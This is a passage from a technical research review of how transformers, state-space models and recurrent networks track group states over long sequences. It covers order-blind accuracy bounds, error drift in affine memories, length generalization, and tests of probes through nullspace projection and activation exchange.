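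Much longer training made little difference on $S_4$. After five million updates on 1.28 billion sequences, the model's exact range was nine shuffles, using a threshold of 75% accuracy at every position. Over positions 17 to 100, it gave the right parity 99.67% of the time, and when the parity was right, it gave the exact arrangement 8.28% of the time. Its accuracy on the six-class quotient never rose above 34.1%. Guessing from parity alone gives 33.3%, since parity rules out three of the six classes. At positions 101 to 128, beyond the training length, exact accuracy fell to 4.4%, which is close to blind guessing, so the model had probably stopped tracking parity too.

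In a different set-up, Zhang and Li trained a three-layer transformer on sequences that contained only odd shuffles of four objects, and it lost detail in steps. It gave the exact arrangement up to position 6. Its accuracy at identifying which of six classes the arrangement belonged to stayed near 100% up to position 20 and fell to 72% by position 100. Its parity predictions stayed accurate throughout, but the position number alone determines parity when every shuffle is odd. Only 5 of the 21 runs in this set-up, which covered seven groups, kept track of intermediate classes.

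### What can be known without the order

The accuracies in the table are what one would expect if the models stopped using input order. Zhang and Li call a model order-blind if its output depends only on which elements occurred and how often. They proved that, for sequences of at least three elements, such a model can always determine a property of the final state if and only if that property is constant within each abelianization class.

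Reordering the inputs never changes the class, so an order-blind model can determine it. Such a model must also give the same output for the products $xyz$ and $xzy$, since they contain the same elements, even though the results can differ. For example, starting from ABC, the swap (12) followed by (23) gives BCA, while (23) followed by (12) gives CAB. Repeated exchanges of this kind connect all members of a class, so any property that an order-blind model always gets right must be the same for all of them.

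A model could still beat $1/f$ on average, because some collections of inputs make certain products more likely. In the extreme case, if every input is "do nothing", the order is irrelevant and the answer is certain. Zhang and Li proved that this advantage vanishes. If $C_t$ is the best possible order-blind accuracy after $t$ random elements of a finite group, then

$$C_t - \frac{1}{f} \le \frac{f-1}{f}\,\sqrt{(t+3)\,2^{-(t+1)}}.$$

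For $S_4$ after 17 shuffles, the bound on the advantage is 0.8 percentage points, and the numerical estimate of its true value is about 0.07 points. The models therefore did about as well as any method that ignores order.

Zhang and Li then tested whether the models ignored input order. They randomly reordered the inputs up to a given position and compared the model's full output probabilities before and after. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. Within the exact range, reordering changed the outputs. Beyond it, the average divergence in 28 runs on seven groups was between 0.001 and 0.016 bits. Three models that had kept finer, order-dependent classes still responded to reordering, with divergences of 0.24 to 0.54 bits on those classes. As Zhang and Li note, the test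 doesn't prove that the models ignore order completely, and it doesn't explain why training leads to this behavior.

### Probes lose the same detail as the answers

The activations might still have encoded the arrangement even though the answers no longer reflected it. Zhang and Li checked this with linear probes on nine models, three for each of three groups. One probe had to identify the state's class, and another its place in a fixed numbering of that class's members.

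| Group | Class, last layer | Member within the class, last layer | Chance for the member |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_4$ | above 99.9% | 24.85% | 25% |
| SL(2,3) | above 99.9% | 12.60% | 12.5% |
| $S_4$ | above 99.9% | 8.24% | 8.33% |

The state that the probes could decode had lost the same detail as the answers. Zhang and Li fitted the probes at positions 17 to 100, where the answers fail, so the result can't be explained by probes failing to generalize from short sequences to long ones.

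A linear probe can miss information that a model's activations contain. In a model trained on $D_4$, the eight symmetries of a square, Zhang and Li found a learned feature that a linear probe read with only 51.1% accuracy, close to guessing. The activations represented it as the product of two other features, both linearly readable. The original shuffles also remain in a transformer's context, so the probes show only that the vector at the current position no longer held the exact state in a linearly readable form.

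The probes also don't show whether the decodable state or the answers fail first, because Zhang and Li pooled positions 17 to 100, well past the range where the models answer exactly. Near the edge of that range, around the ninth shuffle on $S_4$, the decodable state could fail slightly before or after the answers.

### State-space models and recurrent networks

Mamba-2, a state-space model, also learned to track the same classes but not the exact answers. Zhang and Li trained two-layer versions of about the same size as the transformers on $D_4$, $A_4$ and $S_4$. At the higher of two learning rates, two of three runs on each group identified the class more than 99% of the time. When these runs got the class right, their exact accuracy was within about 0.1 percentage points of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/12, respectively. The third run identified the class 98% of the time on $D_4$, 64% on $A_4$ and 66%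 on $S_4$. No run reached 90% exact accuracy. This comparison used only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether Mamba-2's memory held information that was missing from its answers.

LSTMs and GRUs are older recurrent networks that update their memory with a nonlinear function. All 18 LSTM runs and all 18 GRU runs on these three groups learned to track the full state over the training length. Many first passed through the accuracy levels at which transformers stopped. LSTMs on $S_4$, for instance, spent some time at 1/12 and then at 1/4 before reaching full accuracy.

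On $A_5$, the even shuffles of five objects, the recurrent networks also went through a stage of tracking classes that do not form a quotient. At suitable learning rates, all six runs stayed for a time at about 1/3 accuracy. They were then tracking the positions of two of the five objects, which leaves three possible even shuffles. All six later reached near-exact tracking, though one subsequently lost it.

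A model can keep these classes up to date if it processes shuffles one at a time, because each shuffle determines where the two tracked objects go next, but it can't use the classes to merge segments. Suppose a model has recorded where objects A and B are after the first half of a sequence. To update the record, it needs the second half's effect on those two positions, but a summary of the second half in the same form covers only the effect on the positions where A and B originally started. Zhang and Li proved that if summaries of arbitrary segments can be merged exactly, the classes they distinguish must form a quotient. This fits the merging that Li and colleagues found in transformers, although the proof doesn't establish how any particular network works.

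Zhang and Li found no classes outside the quotients in a survey of 41 trained transformers. Such classes appeared briefly in a transformer they modified to feed each position's last-layer vector into the first layer at the next position. With four rounds of this feedback, three runs on $S_4$ ended at 14%, 27% and 54% exact accuracy, compared with about 8% without it. The feedback also added computation and effective depth, so the gain may not come from recurrence alone.

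The recurrent networks did use these classes. In four of the six networks trained on $A_5$, the average memory states for the 20 classes lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron in three dimensions. The other two needed seven dimensions. When Zhang and Li replaced only these few components with those from another sequence, the answers over the next 50 shuffles followed the other sequence's class 90.0% to 99.9% of the time.

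### Why training stops short

$S_3$, $A_4$, $S_4$ and $D_4$ are all solvable, so the circuit limit cannot explain an exact range of only nine shuffles.

Restricting the inputs can remove the failure. When any of the eight elements of $D_4$ could occur, a three-layer transformer had an exact range of 12 to 22. When Zhang and Li allowed only quarter-turns and one reflection, the same architecture was right more than 99.9% of the time. With these two inputs, the full state follows from three counts, each taken modulo 2: the number of turns, the number of reflections and the number of turns at even positions. Probes recovered such running counts, and replacing activations changed the answers as expected from these counts. The model handled order by counting, a method that doesn't work for the full set of inputs.

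Zhang and Li also found that each training example's gradient still pushes the model towards the right member of a class, but examples with different right members push in different directions. At position 40, these gradients largely cancelled out, and their sum was 0.8% to 3.3% as large as it would have been had they all pointed the same way. Experiments that altered the gradients did not extend the exact range, so it is still unclear whether this cancellation causes the plateau.

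Part of the explanation may be that transformers learn each length separately. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many training sequences a model needs to learn a task reliably. Their more than 200,000 training runs covered addition modulo various numbers and shuffles of five objects. The table shows the results for parity when the model had to give the state after every input and was trained on a mix of all lengths up to a maximum.

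| Maximum length | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 layers | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, 1 layer | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Longer sequences contain more updates to learn from. As the maximum length grew, the LSTM needed no more training sequences, while the transformer needed hundreds of times more. When every sequence had length 30, the transformer needed only 1,200 sequences, about a tenth as many as for the mixture of lengths.

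To measure how much learning carries over between lengths, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared models trained on a single length with one model trained on all of them:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

Here $N_n$ is the number of sequences needed to learn length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number needed to learn all lengths up to $L$ together. A $\kappa$ well above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. For addition modulo 5, $\kappa$ was well above 1 for LSTMs and for state-space models with full transition matrices when they output the state after each input. For transformers it was around 1 or lower in every format. It was lowest, at 0.28, when the transformer read the whole input and then wrote out all the intermediate sums. In that format, a single model for all lengths needed more than three times as much data as separate models for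 each length combined. Mamba's $\kappa$ was somewhat higher than the transformer's in two of the three formats, but far lower than that of the other recurrent models. The pattern was the same for shuffles of five objects.

The transformers also failed at twice the longest training length. None scored above 0.04 on modular addition, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. LSTMs and state-space models with full transition matrices scored 1 or close to it in most settings, provided they had learned to output the state after each input.

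Ebrahimi and colleagues infer from the amount of data needed that models learn a separate solution for each length, without examining the networks' internal computations. The associative method reuses shorter segments for longer sequences, so it isn't a separate solution for every length. But in its idealized form, layer $l$ must fetch a result from exactly $2^{l-1}$ positions back. Sequences of up to 100 shuffles never require the merge needed beyond 128, so training on them would leave even an associative model tied to its training length.

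Even when a transformer writes out its steps, how well it tracks state still depends on the type of update. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that one-layer transformers can learn to track state this way through gradient descent. In its experiments, the models tracked rotations in a cycle of six over much longer sequences than they had trained on, but generalized poorly for the symmetric group.

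Building the merging into the architecture worked better. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) trained models on 4 to 18 shuffles of five objects and tested them on up to 180. A model with a built-in scan that merges segments this way kept a very low error rate well beyond the training lengths. GPT-2 and Mamba did much worse, with Mamba slightly ahead.

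## How the hidden state of recurrent models drifts until answers fail

Because a recurrent model reuses its memory at every token, small errors in it can accumulate. Chung and colleagues proved that models with an affine recurrence, including Mamba and DeltaNet, cannot remove these errors without also weakening the distinctions between states. They then measured how the errors build up in trained models until the answers fail.

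### Why an affine memory cannot correct itself

Consider a sequence of updates that puts every arrangement back as it was, such as the same swap made twice. Let the vector $c_g$ represent arrangement $g$ in the model's memory. A perfect tracker must bring each $c_g$ back to itself by the end of this sequence. A series of affine updates amounts to a single affine update. The whole sequence therefore acts on the memory as $F(h) = Ah + b$, with

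$$F(c_g) = A c_g + b = c_g$$

for every arrangement. Subtracting the equations for two arrangements $g$ and $g'$ removes $b$:

$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}.$$

So $A$ leaves all differences between representations unchanged, along with all combinations of these differences. If the memory contains an error $\delta$ in one of these directions, then

$$F(c_g + \delta) = A c_g + A\delta + b = c_g + \delta,$$

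and the error is exactly as large after the sequence as before it. Errors in these directions matter most, because they move the memory from one arrangement's vector towards another's. An affine model can shrink them only by also shrinking the distances between arrangements.

A nonlinear memory does not face this trade-off. Suppose a single number stores one of two states, 0.9575 or −0.9575, and the update for "do nothing" is $h \mapsto \tanh(2h)$. This map leaves both values unchanged. If the memory holds 0.8575 instead of 0.9575, it moves to 0.937 after one update and 0.954 after two, so the error falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and then to 0.0035. The error shrinks because the map has a slope of only about 0.17 near both stored values, though it is steeper in between. An affine map has the same slope everywhere, and that slope must be 1 to leave both values unchanged, so the error would stay at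 0.1.

Chung and colleagues call such nonlinear models state-dependent, because an update's effect on an error depends on the current state of the memory. State dependence makes correction possible but does not guarantee it, since the map must also shrink small errors around every representation, as the example does around both of its values.

The theorem also covers some models that represent one arrangement by several memory vectors. For these models, it applies to the average vector for each arrangement, if the sequence preserves each arrangement's distribution of vectors and the averages differ. If two arrangements have the same average but differ in another way, the theorem does not apply to the directions that separate them.

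### How long errors take to matter

In a trained model, each pass through such a sequence adds a small new error. Write $\eta_j$ for the part of it that lies along the state-separating directions. Since the affine update removes nothing, the total after $t$ passes is

$$e(t) = e(0) + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \eta_j .$$

To relate this to the answers, Chung and colleagues multiply the vector that feeds the output layer by the output weights, which gives one score per state. They then compare two distances between these sets of scores. The within-state spread $R(t)$ is the average distance from a sequence's scores to the centre of all sequences in the same state. The separation $M(t)$ is the smallest distance between the centres of two different states. Their ratio is

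$$q(t) = \frac{R(t)}{M(t)} .$$

When $q$ is below 1/2, a sequence at the average distance from its own centre is still closer to that centre than to any other. If the errors have an average $\bar\eta$ that points in a consistent direction, and the separation stays near $M$, then $q$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ after about

$$T_{\text{cross}} \approx \frac{\tau M}{\lVert W_{\text{out}}\,\bar\eta \rVert}$$

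steps, where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix of output weights. With a separation of 2, a threshold of 1/2 and a drift of 0.01 per step, this comes to $0.5 \times 2 / 0.01 = 100$ steps. Halving the drift doubles the time.

The estimate depends heavily on the errors having a consistent direction. If errors of the same size were independent and had random signs, their total would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, so reaching the same total would take roughly 10,000 steps. Chung and colleagues cannot recover the drift $\bar\eta$ from a trained model, so they tested the formula only through its observable consequences.

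The number of states also matters, because more states leave less room between them. In two dimensions, if all the centres lie within a distance $B$ of their average, a bound in the paper limits the smallest separation between centres to $1.38B$ for six states and $0.20B$ for 120. With the same drift, the longest possible crossing time would be about seven times shorter for 120 states than for six. A model can offset this by spreading its states over more dimensions.

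### How far trained models tracked the state

The experiments used three tasks: parity ($C_2$), counting modulo 6 ($C_6$) and shuffles of three objects ($S_3$). Models had to output the current state after every input. Training sequences grew from length 2 to length 60. Chung and colleagues tested the models, without further training, on 2,000 new sequences at each length from 100 to 1,000, in steps of 100. A model passed at a given length if its accuracy was at least 90%.

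The table gives the longest length that the best of 81 runs passed for each model, task and depth. One-layer results are before the slash and two-layer results are after it. A dash means training never succeeded at length 60.

| Model | Memory update | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
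| Negative Mamba | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated network | affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh network | state-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated network | state-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

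Negative Mamba is Mamba with diagonal entries between −1 and 1. The token-gated and state-gated networks both multiply the memory by a full matrix and then scale each entry by a gate. The token-gated network's gate depends only on the current token, which keeps the update affine, while the state-gated network's gate also depends on the memory.

Both state-dependent models passed at every length on every task, with all three random seeds. Results for the affine models varied widely. The two-layer token-gated network passed at length 1,000 on $S_3$ in its best run, but averaged 467 over the three seeds. The best run is consistent with the theorem, which sets no length at which an affine model must fail. On $A_4$, the even shuffles of four objects, both state-dependent models again reached 1,000. The token-gated network reached 500 at most, while Negative Mamba and Mamba-3 never learned the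 task.

Drift doesn't explain the dashes, which mark models that failed to learn sequences of length 60 or less. The limits on what diagonal updates can express may explain why one-layer Mamba and Mamba-3 failed on $S_3$. Drift better explains the models that learned the task but failed at some longer length. A transformer trained the same way learned parity and counting but passed no length beyond 60, and it did not learn $S_3$. Chung and colleagues don't apply their error analysis to it because it has no recurrent memory.

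Chung and colleagues also tested whether any nonlinearity would work, by changing only the function that a simple one-layer network applies to its memory. On $S_3$, versions with tanh, ReLU (which sets negative entries to zero) and three functions that compare or sort pairs of values all passed length 1,000. Versions that only rescaled the whole vector, through layer normalization or by fixing its length, never learned the task. They suggest that rescaling the whole vector treats nearly all state-separating directions alike and so behaves much like an affine map, though they call this an intuition, not a proof.

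Li and Lu (2026), in *State Propagation Also Satisfies*, found a similar pattern in small three-layer models trained on sequences of length 16. At length 64, a tanh network still scored 100% on counting modulo 3, while a version of Mamba that allowed negative transitions scored 56%. The same Mamba scored only 66% on parity, although Negative Mamba, trained to length 60, passed length 1,000 on that task. How far a model tracks parity therefore depends on more than whether it allows negative transitions.

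### What happens to an injected error

Chung and colleagues tested correction directly by adding random noise (standard deviation 0.01) to the recurrent memory at step 20. They ran the same sequence with and without the noise and measured how the difference between the two memories changed. The table shows the median size of this difference in one-layer models on $S_3$, relative to its initial size. The last step is the longest length the model passed, or 60 if it never learned the task.

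| Model | Step | Remaining error, relative to the injected error |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 0.26 |
| Mamba-3 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Negative Mamba | 100 | 0.47 |
| Token-gated network | 500 | 400,000,000,000 |
| tanh network | 1,000 | 0.000005 |
| State-gated network | 1,000 | 0.00004 |

The state-dependent models removed almost all of the error within tens of steps. The error shrank in the Mamba models because their updates shrink everything in memory, including the differences between states. Gated DeltaProduct, which tracked $S_3$ for longer than these models, reduced the error only to 0.44 of its original size.

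In the token-gated network, the error grew by a factor of hundreds of billions, yet the model still passed length 500. Its update enlarges the whole memory, so the distances between states grew along with the errors. Whether the answers stay correct depends on the ratio between the two, which $q$ measures, not on the size of the error alone.

### Why parity is a weak test

Several affine models passed length 1,000 on parity, but a model can do this without correcting any errors. Suppose the memory holds +1 for even and −1 for odd, and each flip multiplies it by −1. If an error turns +1 into +1.3, the memory alternates between −1.3 and +1.3. The error never shrinks, but the sign of the memory still gives the right answer. A constant bias added at each flip does little harm either, because the next flip reverses its sign and it cancels the new bias.

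The more states a model tracks, the less its memory can drift before it gives a wrong answer. If $k$ states are evenly spaced on a circle, the memory can be off by up to $180°/k$ before it is closer to a neighbouring state, which is 90° for two states and 30° for six. AUSSM, a state-space model whose updates are pure rotations, can represent both parity and counting modulo 6. With one layer, its best run passed length 1,000 on parity but only 200 on counting modulo 6.

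### Whether the state fails before the answers

On $S_3$, $q$ started below 1/2 in one-layer Negative Mamba, Gated DeltaProduct and the token-gated network. It rose past 1/2 before the longest length at which each model passed, which was 100, 400 and 500 respectively. In one-layer Mamba and Mamba-3, $q$ was above 1/2 from the start, but these models had not learned $S_3$, so they had no later failure that a crossing could precede. In the two state-dependent networks, $q$ stayed below 1/2 throughout.

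Chung and colleagues then compared the crossing time with the longest length passed across 107 runs on $S_3$ and found a correlation of 0.87 between their logarithms. The median value of $q$ at the longest length passed was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.08).

These figures suggest that the lead comes largely from the choice of threshold. A ratio that rises gradually crosses 1/2 before it reaches 1, and if it rises in proportion to time, it does so at half the length. With a threshold of 1, the typical crossing would fall close to the longest length passed, and with a threshold of 2 it would usually come later. Chung and colleagues repeated the correlation with other thresholds, both for the output scores and for the vector that feeds the output layer.

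| Threshold for $q$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, output scores | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Correlation, vector before the output layer | none | none | none | 0.77 | 0.93 |

For the output scores, thresholds of 2 and 4 predict the failure length as well as a threshold of 1/2 does. The correlation therefore supports the claim that accumulated spread determines when the answers fail, but it doesn't show that the state fails first.

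Answers can also stay correct past $q = 1/2$ for a geometric reason. The spread $R$ measures the full distance from the centre, but only the part of an error that points towards another state can change the answer. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with equal spread in each of the five dimensions that the centres of six states can span. A sequence is then closer to the nearest other centre than to its own about 1.7% of the time at $q = 1/2$, and about 14% of the time at $q = 1$. Since a model passes with up to 10% errors, failure somewhere near $q = 1$ is unsurprising.

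The measurements are also coarse in time. The accuracy tests were mostly 100 steps apart. Chung and colleagues averaged $R$ and $M$ over 50 steps, counted crossings only after length 60, and required $q$ to stay above the threshold for 50 steps. If a run's $q$ was already above 1/2 during its training lengths, its crossing is therefore recorded just after step 60. These choices are adequate for comparing runs that fail at very different lengths, but not for determining the order of two events a few dozen steps apart.

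Where $q$ is measured matters even more. The model's answer is the state with the highest score, and $q$ describes those scores. A rise in $q$ therefore means that the output margin is shrinking, like the falling probabilities that Yang and colleagues saw in Jev before its accuracy dropped. It is not evidence that a separate internal record decayed while the readout kept working.

In the vector before the output layer, $q$ was already above 1 in every run at the first step after the training length, even in runs that kept answering correctly for hundreds more steps. Every run therefore has the same crossing time for the lower thresholds, so the table shows no correlation for them. This vector has 698 entries, and much of the spread lies in directions that don't affect the output. Even in the tanh network, which passed every length, the median spread along the state-separating directions was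 0.65 times the smallest separation at step 1,000. Applying the 1/2 threshold to this vector would wrongly suggest that the network had lost track of the state.

When the answers failed, the spread had grown to about the size of the separation. This counts against an alternative explanation, in which the average memory vectors moved over time until the fixed output weights no longer fitted them, even though the states were still well separated. Chung and colleagues recomputed the centres at every step, so a shift of this kind would have left $q$ small. For the same reason, $q$ misses any drift that is identical for all sequences in a state, since the centre moves with them. Only drift that differs between sequences can produce the rise they measured.

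The direction of the spread also changed as failure approached. In Negative Mamba and the token-gated network, most of the spread in the vector before the output layer at first lay outside the directions that separate the states. Near the longest length each model passed, most of it lay inside those directions. In the state-dependent networks, most of it stayed outside. This fits the theorem and places the harmful change close to the failure.

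So in these affine models the margin between states shrinks gradually, and the answers become wrong once the states overlap in the output scores. Chung and colleagues did not train a separate probe, so a decoder using other directions in the hidden state might still recover the correct state after the model starts answering incorrectly.

### When the updates themselves are uncertain

Affine models can track state for longer when the text repeats parts of the state. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict Python sessions that shuffled five variables and printed some of their values. The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with a print at least every eight commands. DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2 reliably tracked the variables over 128 commands with prints 16 commands apart. A transformer of the same size and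 a DeltaNet with $\beta$ capped at 1 did not.

When a value is printed, the model's update can correct the memory by overwriting the matching part with the right content. The theorem of Chung and colleagues does not rule this out, because it concerns sequences that preserve every possible state, and a printed value is compatible with only some states.

Real programs are also hard to track when the text doesn't show exactly what happened. For example, a line may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. The model then needs a probability for each possible state, and Siems and colleagues show that a linear update can make these probabilities fade. Suppose the memory starts with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2 for three states. In each round, a system in state 2 or 3 moves to state 1 with probability 1/2, and then a print statement shows that it is not in state 1. The correct probabilities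 after every round are still 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

A linear update can set the first number to zero, but it cannot divide the other two by their sum, because division by a quantity in the memory is not linear. The memory therefore holds 0, 1/4, 1/4 after one round and 0, 1/8, 1/8 after two. A decoder that rescales the numbers still gets the right probabilities. After 23 rounds, both numbers equal the smallest positive value that the standard 16-bit floating-point format can represent, and soon afterwards they become zero and can no longer be rescaled. A probe of the numbers' absolute size would show steady decay, but a probe of their proportions would show no change until they vanished.

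A memory that stores the probability of each item being in each place does better, because a print can restore the entry it names. But the values stored for an item that no print names can still halve in every round. Siems and colleagues derived this decay for these two ways of storing probabilities but did not measure it in trained models. The decay does not occur when every update is fully visible, as in the group tasks, because the memory can hold a single 1 that moves from state to state.

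### Pretrained models past their training length

Pretrained Mamba models also get worse beyond their training length, and several groups have looked for the cause in their memory. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that most Mamba-2 models recalled a five-digit passkey almost perfectly within their training length of 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, they did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey was recent. Some parts of the memory still held over 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that the memory was so large for the training length that the models never had to learn to forget, so old content interfered with new. In a different setting, *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) found that training length mattered a great deal and memory size had no observable effect.

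In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose that models fail because long texts produce hidden states that did not occur in training. They started training sequences from the final hidden state of an unrelated sequence, a method they call state passing. After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token sequences predicted text well up to 128,000 tokens. The repaired model's hidden state had a larger norm than the original's at almost all positions, so large values alone were not the problem.

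*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the failures to too much forgetting. Each token multiplies the memory by factors below 1, so the contribution of early tokens shrinks exponentially. Channels that covered all 2,000 tokens of the training length did not cover 16,000. Skipping updates for unimportant tokens improved accuracy. One model may retain too much in some parts and forget too much in others. *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured memory norms in a Mamba-2 model at 1,000 and 64,000 tokens of the same kind of text. The largest norm rose from 131 to 1,158, while the smallest fell from 0.0046 to 0.0005.

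These studies measured prediction quality, recall, memory norms and decay factors. None of them trained a probe to read a tracked state, so they don't show whether a decodable state was lost before the answers failed.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, probed the memory of two pretrained Mamba-2 models on a lookup task. The prompt named a person and then listed many entries, and the model had to return that person's entry. Placing a marker word before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists. With the marker, linear probes also read the entry from the memory more accurately and at earlier layers. Copying the values that control memory updates from the marked run to the unmarked run, for just ten tokens, recovered nearly all of the gain. The unmarked entries had therefore been stored poorly from the start. However, the requested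 entry never changed, and the probes compared two kinds of prompt instead of following one memory as the text grew.

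## Testing whether the decoded state is the one the model uses

A probe can read a quantity that the model never uses, in which case a fall in the probe's accuracy on long sequences would not explain why the model's answers go wrong. Researchers usually test whether the model uses the quantity by deleting the direction the probe found and seeing whether the model's accuracy drops. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang showed that this test fails because the quantity remains in the activations after the deletion.

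Jiang used three tasks: parity, shuffles of three objects, and bracket depth, where the model must output the number of open brackets, from 0 to 10, after every token. The small models had four layers and included transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTMs and GRUs. Jiang trained them on sequences of length 40 and tested them at lengths up to 120. At length 120, the LSTM still scored 100% on both parity and shuffles, while Mamba scored 77% on parity and 48% on shuffles, and the transformer scored 67% and 42%. Jiang also fine-tuned pretrained Pythia and Mamba models on these tasks.

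### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Let $\hat w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The usual test replaces each activation vector $h$ at one layer with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

and runs the rest of the model. Researchers take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model depends on what the probe read, and a tiny drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the layer no longer contains the quantity.

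Suppose the state $y$ is +1 or −1 and the layer stores it twice, as $h = (y, y)$. A probe that reads the first coordinate is always right. Deleting its direction gives $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. If the model's readout uses the second coordinate, accuracy doesn't change, and the model appears to ignore $y$ even though its answers depend entirely on it. If the readout uses the first, accuracy falls to chance even though $y$ is still in the layer. Real probes can also rely mostly on one copy when the other is noisier.

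Jiang fitted a new probe after each deletion, and it recovered the original accuracy in every combination of model and task tested. This happened even when Jiang deleted all the directions the first probe used (five for the six arrangements of three objects).

### Iterative nullspace projection

A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats the deletion until linear probes stop working:

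1. Fit a linear probe to the activations at one layer.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every activation vector.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than chance, or after a set number of directions.
5. Run the model with all these directions removed and measure its accuracy.

In the example, the first round leaves $(0, y)$, the second leaves $(0, 0)$, and the third probe can only guess.

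Removing many directions can harm a model whatever they contain. As a control, Jiang removed the same number of random directions at the same layer. To compare tasks with different chance levels, Jiang divided each drop in accuracy by the model's original margin over chance:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

A loss of 0 means no effect, and a loss of 1 means the model performs at chance. The table shows averages over four fine-tuning runs.

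| Task | Model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 98.1% | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 98.0% | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia-160M | 98.5% | 42.0% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba-130M | 98.7% | 49.2% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

For a model that starts at 99% on parity, a loss of 0.71 means falling to 64%, and a loss of 0.89 means falling to 55%. The usual test, deleting a single direction, had produced last-layer losses on parity of only 0.036 for Pythia and 0.0002 for Mamba, so Mamba's last layer would have seemed irrelevant to its answers.

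The parity results are clearer than those for bracket depth. Jiang removed up to 256 of the 768 dimensions in a layer, and in Pythia, removing that many random directions alone lowered performance on bracket depth by 0.42. The erasure was also incomplete, because probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

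In the small models, the method worked well on shuffles of three objects. The losses were 0.97 for the transformer and Mamba and 0.98 for Mamba-2, compared with 0.04 or less for random directions.

### More precise ways to erase a state

Iterative nullspace projection can remove other information along with its target. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, tested this on BERT, an older transformer that predicts words. To remove information about the grammatical relations between words, the method removed 779 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 9%. Removing 779 random directions instead lowered it to 5%. For two of the three properties tested, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did, so the drops didn't show that BERT used those two properties.

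Mean projection instead computes its directions from the average activation vector of each class. For grammatical relations, it needed to remove only 41 directions. Accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 94% when random directions were removed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the altered model the correct labels. Accuracy recovered to 97% after mean projection but only to 87% after iterative projection, so iterative projection had evidently destroyed something besides the labels.

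*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant prediction, as measured by standard training losses, if and only if all classes have the same average vector. Class averages are enough because the average score that a linear classifier gives to a class is the score of that class's average vector. In the example $h = (y, y)$, the averages are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so removing the direction $(1,1)$ removes both copies of $y$ in one step.

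Parity has only two classes, so removing one suitable direction would be enough to stop linear probes from decoding it. Iterative projection removed an average of 140 directions in Pythia and 255 in Mamba, and linear probes could still sometimes decode parity. All these methods treat a state as erased once linear probes can't decode it, so they could miss a state like the one Zhang and Li found in a transformer, which the activations encoded as a product of two features.

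### Exchanging states between runs

Another way to test use is to copy activations from one run into another. Jiang paired sequences that had different correct answers at a middle position. At the second-to-last layer of the fine-tuned Mamba, he copied the vector at that position from one run to the other. The copy recovered 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's score between the two runs on parity, and 98.4% on bracket depth. The vector was nearly sufficient for the answer at that position, even though the memory still came from the sequence in the receiving run. However, only one layer followed, and the copy transferred everything else in the vector along with the state. Zhang and Li made a more specific exchange in recurrent networks, replacing only a few components of the memory.

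Exchanges can have large effects where deletions have almost none. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied recurrent networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Deleting the directions identified by probes changed performance about as little as deleting random directions, while interventions on the whole state had much larger effects. Given Jiang's results, the small effects of deletion don't rule out that the networks used the information the probes decoded.

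### The most readable layer

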